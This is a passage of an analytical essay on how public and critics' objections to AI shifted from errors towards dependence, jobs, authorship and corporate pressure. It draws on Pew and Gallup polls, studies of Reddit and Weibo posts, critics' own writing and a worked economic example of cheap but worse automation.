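| Reason | 2021: those more concerned | 2021: all adults | 2025: those who saw high risk | 2025: all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 19% | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| Flaws or mistakes in the technology | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Relying on AI too much | 7% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| AI becoming too powerful or taking over | 8% | 3% | 9% | 5% |
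| People misusing AI | 8% | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Privacy | 16% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

The biggest change is the growth in concern about what AI does to people's minds and relationships. In 2025, 27 per cent of those who saw high risk, or about 15 per cent of all adults, said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Most of them feared that people would become dependent, lazy or less able to think. One, a schoolteacher, wanted children to struggle with difficult work instead of passing it to a machine. In 2021, at most 7 per cent of all adults raised either of the closest themes, over-reliance and the loss of human qualities.

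The next most common theme in 2025 was harm to accurate information, which 18 per cent of the group named, or 10 per cent of all adults. Within the group, 11 per cent feared that people would be unable to tell what is real, 6 per cent mentioned misinformation, and only 3 per cent mentioned AI's own mistakes, including hallucinations. Better models could reduce those mistakes while making fake pictures and videos more convincing, so the worry about telling what is real would grow.

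Another 6 per cent of the group said that AI was unproven or that they did not trust it. Some of them may have been thinking of false answers, but even if all of them were, they and the 3 per cent would together make up only about 5 per cent of all adults.

### Why the two sets of answers are hard to compare

The 2021 question was about a feeling, while the 2025 question was about risks to society. In 2021, people who were equally concerned and excited were not asked to explain their concern. In 2025, people who saw both high risks and high benefits (15 per cent of adults) could be asked about the risks. The shares of all adults are minimum figures because people who were not asked may have had the same worries.

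Pew also grouped hacking with privacy in 2021 but with criminal misuse in 2025, which may explain part of the apparent fall in concern about privacy and part of the rise in concern about misuse. In 2025, 16 per cent of the group gave no answer. Leaving them out would raise the share naming job loss to about 11 per cent of the group and 6 per cent of all adults. The fall from 7 to 5 per cent in the share of all adults naming job loss is therefore too small to mean much.

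The meaning of "AI" had also changed. The 2021 survey covered facial recognition, driverless cars and software that looks for false information on social media at length, so people who mentioned flaws in the technology were probably not thinking of chatbots that invent court cases.

The evidence that worry about human abilities has grown is more convincing. In 2025 Pew asked the other half of its sample about AI's benefits, and 421 people who rated them as low or very low explained why. Their most common reason was harm to human abilities, which 32 per cent gave, compared with 7 per cent for job loss and 3 per cent for AI's mistakes. In a separate multiple-choice question, 51 per cent of all adults said they were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own.

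Open-ended answers also depend heavily on what the question is about. In 2025, only 2 per cent of those who saw high risk from AI mentioned the environment. When Gallup asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons in 2026, half mentioned the use of resources.

The most serious gap is that neither survey covers 2023, when complaints about accuracy are usually said to have peaked. The share of people worried about AI's mistakes could have risen that year and fallen again by 2025. The two surveys show only that mistakes were a minor reason for concern before ChatGPT's release and again two and a half years after it.

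### More people expect job losses

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, though they seldom name job loss as the main risk. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of adults now think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Only 5 per cent of all adults expect more jobs.

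These figures are compatible with the open-ended answers. A father may expect AI to destroy jobs and still say that his main worry is his daughter's ability to think for herself. His expectation of job losses would then show up only in a survey that asked about jobs directly. The dates also differ. Pew last asked for reasons in June 2025, so its answers would not reflect any later rise in the importance of jobs.

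Pessimism about jobs was already common when the complaint about accuracy was new. UPI (2023) reported in April that 62 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey expected AI to have a major effect on workers over 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected one on themselves. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 79 per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, compared with 73 per cent in 2025 and 75 per cent before that.

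The expectation that AI would eliminate jobs grew while people were still concerned about false answers, and even though employment data show no general loss of jobs so far. The public is not necessarily mistaken, because Pew and Gallup asked what people expected to happen, not whether jobs had already been lost.

### Why Gallup's figures improved while Pew's did not

In the 2023 Bentley-Gallup survey, 40 per cent of respondents said AI does more harm than good, rather than more good than harm or equal amounts of both. By 2025 that figure had fallen to 31 per cent, while Pew's measure of concern had fallen only from 52 to 50 per cent. In 2026 Gallup's figure rose to 39 per cent and Pew's returned to 52.

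The most likely explanation is that the two questions measure different things. Gallup asks people to judge AI as a whole, whereas Pew asks how they feel about its *increased* use. For example, an accountant who thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good might by 2025 find it useful for checking spreadsheets, but worry about her son's homework and not want AI in more places. She would now tell Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and still tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited.

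In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52 per cent said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, a smaller share than before. Only 9 per cent said it does more good than harm, down slightly from the previous year. Most people who stopped believing before 2025 that AI does more harm than good therefore probably moved to the middle answer. A survey that asked the same people both questions could test this.

Gallup and Pew Research Center both found wariness of AI among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. The share of that age group with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent in the last year. In February 2026, 48 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over,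 according to Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026). Young adults turned more negative on several differently worded questions, so the change is unlikely to be due to the wording of any one of them.

### Doubts about what AI can do

In 2023 and 2026 Gallup asked Americans to compare AI with people on several tasks. The share who said AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was towards saying AI is about as good as a person. Opinions of how well AI recommends whom to hire hardly changed. The share who said AI was better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26 to 29 per cent.

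Pew found a similar softening when it asked whether people would ever trust AI with important decisions. The share who said no fell from 63 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent in 2025. The share who were unsure rose by ten points, while the share who said yes stayed at 13 per cent.

Of all the polls, Gallup's best support the usual account. Americans became slightly less sceptical of AI's performance between 2023 and 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good was almost the same in both years. But the changes were small compared with how much the models improved, and in 2026 Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup had asked about in both years. Presumably many people had not tried the latest models, or had tried them and were still unimpressed.

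Pew has also asked how people would react if they learned that AI had produced something they liked. In June 2025, 49 per cent said they would like a painting less, and 38 per cent said the same of a song. Seventy-one per cent would think less of a candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked, and 41 per cent would feel worse about a helpful customer service chat if they learned that the representative was a chatbot.

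Poor performance can't explain those answers, because Pew asked people to suppose that the painting, song, speech or conversation was good. It may explain some others, such as the 56 per cent who would be less confident in what they had learned from a news article if AI had written it, even after learning a lot from it. A cautious reader could have good reason for that. People may also exaggerate their reactions to an imagined case. When Raj and colleagues gave people real texts to read, a label mentioning AI lowered their ratings by only about 6 per cent. Pew has published only one year of answers to these questions, so they can't show whether the dislike is growing.

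### What people posted on ChatGPT's Reddit forum

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines subjects that people raised themselves, whereas polls mostly record opinions on subjects the pollster chose. The study covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. It excludes deleted posts and those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

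Software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found 128 recurring themes. The researchers discarded 42 that were too general, too rare, or about image generation or product releases. A language model labelled each post with any of the remaining 86 themes it contained, so the researchers could track each theme's daily share of posts.

In January 2023, 61 per cent of requests for help asked for guidance, such as how to use ChatGPT, and 17 per cent said that it was not working as expected. By November 2025, the share asking for guidance had fallen to 26 per cent and the share reporting problems had risen to 32 per cent. Dai and colleagues think that people had come to expect ChatGPT to work and now posted when it did not.

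It would be easy to read this as a near doubling of complaints about faults. But one share can grow simply because another has shrunk. Without the questions about how to use ChatGPT, the share of faults among the remaining requests is almost the same at both dates:

January 2023: 17 ÷ (100 − 61) = 44 per cent

November 2025: 32 ÷ (100 − 26) = 43 per cent

These figures don't show that faults had become more common relative to other problems, or that complaints about faults were fading away as the usual account would predict. The category is broad, since "not working" could mean a login failure as well as a false answer.

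Interest in how language models represent knowledge fell substantially, as did speculation about the technology's future. People who used a chatbot every day had apparently become less interested in the 2023 argument about whether chatbots can understand anything. Posts about privacy became more common, perhaps because people were telling ChatGPT more about themselves.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the update that made the chatbot flatter its users. Dai and colleagues calculate that their method could have detected the increase by October 2024. Few of the posts about therapy were protests, though. Among those that did not mention companionship, 20 per cent told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts.

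Users' attachment to GPT-4o led to complaints when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the week after the release, 1,332 of 4,898 posts expressed anger at a version of the product, objected to losing GPT-4o, or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of these involved emotional support or companionship, although such use made up only about 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in an OpenAI study. These users wanted a familiar companion, so their complaints were about performance only in the sense that GPT-5 did not provide one, and a lower error rate would not have helped them. The parents who sued OpenAI saw the same kind of attachment as the danger.

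Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more often male and white than the general population, and this forum probably attracts few people who refuse to use ChatGPT. People also tend to post about what surprises or upsets them, so an invented citation might have been worth a post in early 2023 but too ordinary to mention by 2025. A theme can therefore become less common because the problem has gone away or because people have got used to it.

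### What people posted on Weibo

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) analysed posts on Weibo, a large Chinese social network, in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. They used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 different posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024. A program picked out about 204,000 that seemed to discuss AI's effects on society. A language model then checked these, sorted about 152,000 of them by topic, and labelled nearly all of those as positive, neutral or negative.

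Work and productivity was the largest topic, at 37 per cent of posts, but its share fell by about 8 points over 20 months. Education gained almost 7 points and emotional interaction with chatbots gained 4. This resembles the American shift towards worries about learning and dependence, but it is weaker evidence of a shift in complaints, because most posts about work and education were neutral or gave information.

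Lai and colleagues found no clear change in attitude. After they adjusted for changes in topics and search terms, the share of negative posts rose by 0.3 points, and the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 2.5.

The adjustment matters because some topics attract far more hostility than others. Of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes, 83 per cent were negative. Suppose that 10 per cent of all posts are about deepfakes, and that 80 per cent of those are negative, compared with 20 per cent of other posts. Then 26 per cent of all posts are negative. If deepfakes grow to 20 per cent of posts, the negative share rises to 32 per cent, even though people are no more hostile about any subject than before. A burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 changed the mix in this way. Lai and colleagues repeated their analysis without that month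 and still found the shifts in the main topics.

The study is a poor test of whether complaints about accuracy declined. Its first step removed posts that did not discuss consequences for society, so it would probably have excluded a post that only complained that a chatbot got a date wrong. The posts also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and they reflect what people chose to say in public on one Chinese platform.

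### Use and concern have risen together

Chatbot use among American adults has more than doubled since 2023, and awareness of AI has grown, but concern about it has not fallen. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2023, as concern jumped. By 2025 that share had reached 47 per cent, while concern stayed about the same.

At any one time, people who use AI more are less worried about it. In the 2025 survey, 42 per cent of those who thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought they did so less than several times a week. In Lai and colleagues' online survey of 934 Chinese adults, people who used generative AI more often also trusted it more. But people who like a technology tend to use it more, so neither survey shows that using AI makes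 people like it.

Even if it did, the effect on the national figure would have been small. The share of Americans who said they interacted with AI less than several times a week fell from 44 per cent in December 2022 to 38 per cent in June 2025. If that 6 per cent of adults had joined the heaviest users and adopted their attitudes, concern would have dropped by only about one point:

0.06 × (62 − 42) = 1.2

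Pew asks people how often they think they interact with any AI, which may include recommendations on a shopping site, so the answers understate how quickly people took up chatbots. Young adults provide a stronger reason to doubt that familiarity brings comfort. In 2025 they had heard more about AI than older people and were more likely than those over 65 to use it several times a day, and their concern has risen the most since.

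Americans are also unusually worried. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 34 per cent (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*). A single year of results can't show whether concern in other countries jumped and then levelled off, as it did in the United States, but it is a good reason not to treat American opinion as the world's.

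### How far the usual account holds

The usual account fits the American public least well. The polls don't establish whether people worried most about accuracy in 2023, but they do show that worry about jobs didn't come later, since three-quarters of Americans already expected job losses. The complaint that had clearly grown by 2025 was about dependence and declining skills, which the usual account leaves out. Few people raised authorship. Only 4 per cent of those who saw high risk in 2025, or about 2 per cent of adults, gave a reason to do with education or with art and artists, even though authors and artists had been suing AI companies for more than two years.

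Chatbot users still complain about performance, but their idea of bad performance has changed, because someone who relies on ChatGPT for work or companionship notices different failures from someone trying it for the first time. The Reddit study supports one part of the usual account, that users lost interest in what kind of thing a chatbot is.

The evidence on experts is thinner, and comes from one survey of people who know the technology well and may depend on it for a living. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds* reports that 47 per cent of AI experts were more excited than concerned, while 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited. Both groups cited inaccurate information as a problem, but the public worried far more about jobs. Critics in universities had been writing about AI's effects since before ChatGPT. Mathematicians come closest to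 the usual account, since errors were no longer part of their most prominent protest by September 2026. But their main complaint by then was about understanding, a complaint that most people outside mathematics have never had reason to make.

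## Why the objections changed: better systems, new critics or moved goalposts

The usual explanation is that AI systems improved and critics had to find something else to complain about. Supporters of the technology often add that the critics never admitted this. Other possible explanations, each of which leads to different predictions, are that new people joined the debate, everyone got used to errors, or journalists lost interest in them.

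| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Systems improved | Complaints about errors faded first where systems improved most, and complaints about the effects of good systems grew there |
| New groups joined | Each complaint rose when the people it affected began to organise, while earlier critics kept their views |
| People got used to errors | People mentioned errors less even while errors were still common |
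| The press moved on | News coverage changed while people gave pollsters much the same answers |
| Critics moved the goalposts | The same people dropped an objection once developers had met it, did not admit this, and reached the same verdict on new grounds |

### New critics, better systems and old errors

The dates suggest that the objections changed because new groups joined the critics. Illustrators protested in December 2022 because ArtStation was showing AI pictures beside theirs. Screenwriters took up the subject in the spring of 2023 because their contract was running out. Residents objected when developers wanted to build data centres near them. Few of these people had ever campaigned about chatbots' mistakes, and none had to change their minds about those mistakes to raise the new objections.

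Newcomers can change the balance of a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 people criticise AI in public in 2023, and 60 of them complain mainly about errors. Over the next three years another 200 people join them, all with other complaints, while the first 100 carry on as before:

2023: 60 ÷ 100 = 60 per cent complain about errors

2026: 60 ÷ 300 = 20 per cent complain about errors

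This can't happen in a national poll, because pollsters sample the whole population each time. More Americans told Pew in 2025 than in 2021 that they feared for human abilities. Some people must have changed their minds, unless the increase came from the different wording of the two questions.

Better systems probably explain part of that change, since few people come to depend on a chatbot that is usually wrong. Improvement is also consistent with what happened in mathematics, where errors were no longer part of the most prominent protest by September 2026. But it does not explain early complaints well. Illustrators sued in January 2023, when image generators still often drew hands with too many fingers, and three-quarters of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

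There is some evidence that people got used to errors. Charlotin, who counts invented court cases, found that interview requests eased while his count was still rising. But people can get used to a chatbot's mistakes without coming to like AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes familiarity and dislike rising together in the United States. Wilkins's headline implies that learning about AI causes the dislike, but neither comparison can establish that. For example, wealthy countries also have more office workers whose tasks a chatbot can do, which might explain their fear.

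The press explanation is the hardest to judge. Few Americans gave AI's mistakes as a reason for worry in either 2021 or 2025. Reporters covering the fake Varghese case and Google's telescope blunder may therefore have made accuracy look like the public's main complaint when it never was. Testing this would require a yearly count of news stories by type of complaint and a 2023 survey of people's reasons for worry. Even if the explanation is right, it can't account for the growing worry about dependence.

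### Following critics through their own writing

A new objection alone doesn't prove that a critic has moved the goalposts. Ted Chiang looks like a possible example, because he wrote about ChatGPT's errors in 2023 and about art in 2024.

But Chiang had already raised authorship in the 2023 essay. *An original idea expressed poorly* (2023) quotes the passage in which he warns writers against starting with "a blurry copy of unoriginal work". He thinks writers have to produce a lot of unoriginal work themselves before they produce anything original, because the hours spent choosing words and rearranging sentences teach them how prose conveys meaning. He applies the same argument to students' essays, so he was making the complaint about schooling within three months of ChatGPT's release. He also feared that machine-made text would make the web a blurrier version of itself, which is close to the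 later complaint about slop. That May, in another New Yorker essay, he compared AI to the management consultants who help companies cut jobs and let executives avoid the blame.

Chiang's 2024 essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", develops his point about writing by arguing that art comes from making a great many choices. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes roughly 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to supply the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them. A lower error rate would not answer this argument, which is consistent with Chiang's earlier views.

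Chiang's narrower claim, that ChatGPT is like a blurry image, is easier to challenge. He based it partly on GPT-3's poor arithmetic, and he said what would make him abandon it. AI systems now prove theorems, and developers routinely train models partly on text that other models wrote. If Chiang still defends the comparison, he should explain why.

Molly White, a software engineer best known for criticising cryptocurrencies, changed her mind about how well generative AI performs. In her April 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she recalls that her first tests went badly and that she quickly dismissed the technology as "more or less useless". After more practice, she found it good at proofreading, finding a word she couldn't quite remember, and writing short, routine pieces of code. She compares it to "an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern". She still concludes that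 the benefits don't justify the electricity use, the underpaid data-labelling work, the use of people's writing without consent, or the lost jobs.

White conceded that the tools were useful but still opposed the industry. She recalls that ethical concerns had made her reluctant to try the tools at all in the first months, so she did not invent those concerns after losing an argument about performance. This is her own recollection, but it fits what other critics were publishing at the time. She also still objected to the tools' errors and would not trust a language model with anything important.

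White weighed benefits against costs, so her conclusion can go out of date. In 2024 she found that an AI assistant couldn't design a software project, and she had to turn it off while writing a browser extension. By early 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, described telling a model what he wanted, leaving it for four hours and coming back to finished software. Shumer sells such tools and may exaggerate, but anyone who wants to reach White's verdict about the models of 2026 would have to reassess the benefits rather than rely on her 2024 estimate.

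Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* replies to Shumer's advice that critics should update their views. The author calls his post worth reading and does not dispute his account of the software, but complains that he ignores pollution from data centres, threats to unions and the politics of the people in charge. Critics who were already complaining about pollution are not changing the subject when they raise it again, because better software does not address that complaint.

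The nearest example of a moved goalpost involves the phrase "stochastic parrot". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since written that complete AI systems, unlike the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical blog post, she now also defends the phrase as a way to stop people from treating software as human. The blogger agrees that treating software as human is a real problem but denies that the phrase was originally meant to prevent it. The 2021 paper did warn that fluent text can mislead people, though, so Mitchell has at most attached the phrase to an argument the paper already made.

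The same post points out that some people use the slogan to mean that language models are simple, while others mean that nobody is accountable for what the models produce. A critic who says "it's just a stochastic parrot" in both 2021 and 2026 might be making two entirely different claims.

Chiang, White and Mitchell are poor evidence about less prominent critics, because they write under their own names and readers can look up what they said before. People arguing on social media have less reason to be consistent. In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Diehl observes that social media rewards short, extreme statements, whether hostile or enthusiastic, because both supporters and opponents respond to them. Many people there probably do swap one objection for another, but nobody can say how many without following the same accounts for years.

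### Critics who repeat the complaints of 2023

Other writers accuse academic critics of not changing their objections enough. In Vox's *AI doesn’t have to reason to take your job* (2025), Kelsey Piper writes that it was reasonable in 2023 to describe language models as shallow mimics, because they kept failing at basic tasks. Two years later she was still hearing the same dismissal, particularly from academics in linguistics and philosophy. Harry Law, another writer on AI, has made a similar charge.

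Piper's main example is a paper by Apple researchers that drew millions of views to videos explaining that AI can't truly reason. Many summaries left out the paper's point that models were getting better at moderately difficult tasks. Her deeper complaint is that academics who argue about whether a model "really" reasons neglect how it will affect people's work.

Her description fits some critics well. In *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics*, written three years after an April 2023 post on ChatGPT, a researcher at the University at Buffalo finds the situation "basically the same", except that ChatGPT has competitors. That was no longer an accurate description of what the models could do. Bjarnason, a web developer who wrote a book against generative AI, said in 2024 that the industry had not fixed any of the problems he raised in 2023. He cited a study by Magesh and colleagues,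 which found that legal research tools still hallucinate. But in the sentence he quotes, they also report that these tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so even his own evidence showed some progress.

The argument behind the parrot slogan, that text alone can't teach a model meaning, has also become dated. segyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that even if this is true, it hasn't applied to any major model since 2023. Developers now also train models on pictures, and on whether their code runs or their answers are right. A defender could say that a picture is just more data to a computer, which may be true, but that is a different argument and would need its own support.

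In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May, Bender (2026) looks back at five years of people using her phrase. In an encyclopaedia entry published in June, she describes "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from the start, which researchers chose in the 1950s partly to attract funding. She has not moved the goalposts with this objection, but no improvement in the systems would answer it, because the origin of a name is not evidence of how well the product works.

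Not all academics fit Piper's description. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts early dismissals of language models as "autocomplete on steroids" with the impression that current models give.

The two charges make critics look out of date if they repeat their objections and evasive if they change them. White avoided both by saying which of her objections had weakened and which had not.

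### How a worse product can take someone's job

A client may accept worse work because it costs less, so critics can say without contradiction that AI works badly and that it will take jobs. Suppose a firm pays a writer 100 for a draft that is worth 150 to it, and a machine can produce a draft worth only 70 at a cost of 5:

human draft: 150 − 100 = 50

machine draft: 70 − 5 = 65

The firm gains more from the worse draft, because it loses 80 in quality but saves 95 in cost. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast made the same argument without the numbers. Manufacturers have put competitors out of work before by selling lower-quality goods more cheaply, regardless of how powerful the technology was.

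If the machine's draft were worth less than 55, the firm would do better to keep the writer. Somebody who calls AI output worthless therefore can't also expect a well-informed firm to replace people with it, though a badly informed firm still might. MIT Sloan gives the example of Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California car factory and suffered delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted this was a mistake.

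The writer could also keep the job by lowering the fee to 85, which would again give the firm a gain of 65 from the human draft. The writer would then lose 15 on every draft, but employment statistics would not reflect the loss. This would fit the economist Torsten Slok's finding that AI was holding down wages more than employment.

The firm's gain also leaves out costs to other people. If readers spend time worth 30 sorting out the machine draft's mistakes, the total gain drops from 65 to 35, less than the 50 from the human draft. The firm would still switch, because it doesn't pay for the readers' time.

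Before ChatGPT, economists were already discussing technologies that take over many tasks without making production much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call these "so-so technologies" and argue that they threaten employment and wages more than brilliant ones do. Automation takes tasks away from people, but the savings leave somebody with more money to spend, which creates demand for other work. So-so technologies save too little to create much of that demand. Self-checkout tills and automated phone systems are common examples.

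In the example above, the writer loses 100 and the firm gains 15. Even if the firm spent all of that on other people's work, it would replace less than a sixth of the lost income. If the machine's draft were as good as the writer's, worth 150, and still cost 5, the firm's net gain from the draft would rise from 50 to 145. The firm would then have an extra 95 to spend, nearly enough to pay somebody else what the writer lost. On this reasoning, critics who say that AI is mediocre have more reason to worry about jobs in general, though the writer loses the same amount in either case.

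Acemoglu and Restrepo also show that new technology can offset the losses, because it sometimes creates new tasks for people and so raises demand for their labour. They attribute three decades of slow employment growth in the United States to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

Nobody can tell from the model alone whether generative AI is so-so. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) sets out both possibilities. AI could speed up automation without creating good jobs, or it could let workers such as nurses and medical technicians do more valuable work. Early studies gave some support to the hopeful version, because the tools helped less experienced workers most. But that version also assumes that people will do some things better than machines. If AI excelled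 at nearly everything, the firm might spend its extra 95 on more AI. The podcast's host, Jon Bateman, therefore had a point when he replied that many other questions depend on how powerful the technology is. A forecast of mass unemployment, for example, depends on AI being very good, even though a firm can replace one writer with a poor system.

### Propaganda, distrust or pressure

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks campaigners contribute a lot to public hostility towards AI. In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. A British group's study found that warnings of human extinction had largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and harm to the environment worked better, and those about lost jobs and harm to children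 moved people to act. Ng expects a flood of such messages. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he now asks whether opponents hold a consistent position or use whatever worries the public at the time.

This charge of moving the goalposts is more plausible against organisations than against Chiang or White. A campaign that wants to slow AI down for one reason may well advertise another. But Ng admits that warfare, job losses, the environment and children's welfare all deserve serious attention, so he can't dismiss a message just because somebody tested it. Politicians and advertisers, including AI companies, routinely choose the message that works best.

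Ng's evidence shows that campaigners look for worries that people respond to, but it doesn't show that they created those worries. Most Americans expected job losses in 2023, well before this flood of messages. His case is stronger on data centres, because national campaigns could plausibly have led people to greatly overestimate how much power a single chatbot question uses. But residents would know that a new site next door will be large even without a campaign.

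In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that people fear AI partly because the companies selling it told them to. He thinks Dario Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go helped to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying AI, and that executives realised too late that the public was listening. He also points to employers and websites that force AI on people, to data centres, to social media's damage to trust in technology companies, and to resentment of very rich owners.

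Krugman rejects the idea that people always distrust new technology. Americans surveyed in 1999 were very positive about computers and the internet. In 2015, 71 per cent thought that technology companies had a good effect on the country and 17 per cent a bad one, but by 2022 that goodwill had gone. Most of the loss came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused it. His point about the companies' warnings is weaker, because Amodei made that forecast in 2025, when public expectations of job losses were already high. The forecast may have strengthened the fear, but it didn't start it.

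Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review focuses on one of Krugman's reasons. According to *Media Monitor*, he believes that people resent companies' relentless push to put AI into every part of life more than they resent the technology. This would explain why ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026 while opinion was getting worse. Heaven doubts that the users and the critics are separate groups. He is also fairly hopeful, because people have more choice over AI than they had over social media, and American states are considering more than 2,100 AI bills.

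If pressure causes resentment, people who decide how to use AI should like it better than people who have to follow those decisions. The jobs website Glassdoor found roughly this pattern when it analysed mentions of AI in workers' reviews of their employers. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, reports that directors and more senior managers were the most positive, and that insurance claims adjusters were intensely negative. He concludes that whether people like AI at work depends on power. Software engineers were positive on balance, although their jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so exposure can't be the whole explanation. The reviews come from people who chose to write about AI, and managers may also like it because it saves them money.

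Pressure to use AI can't explain all of the dislike, either. Nobody forced AI on the participants in Raj and colleagues' experiments, and they still rated writing lower when it was labeled as AI-generated. People seem to object to AI itself, as well as to having it forced on them.

Companies could let people turn AI off and see how much of the resentment comes from being pushed to use it. Krugman complains that Google put AI into its search results with no way to opt out. Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI music, which will be a small test if the company publishes how many listeners use it and whether they complain less afterwards.
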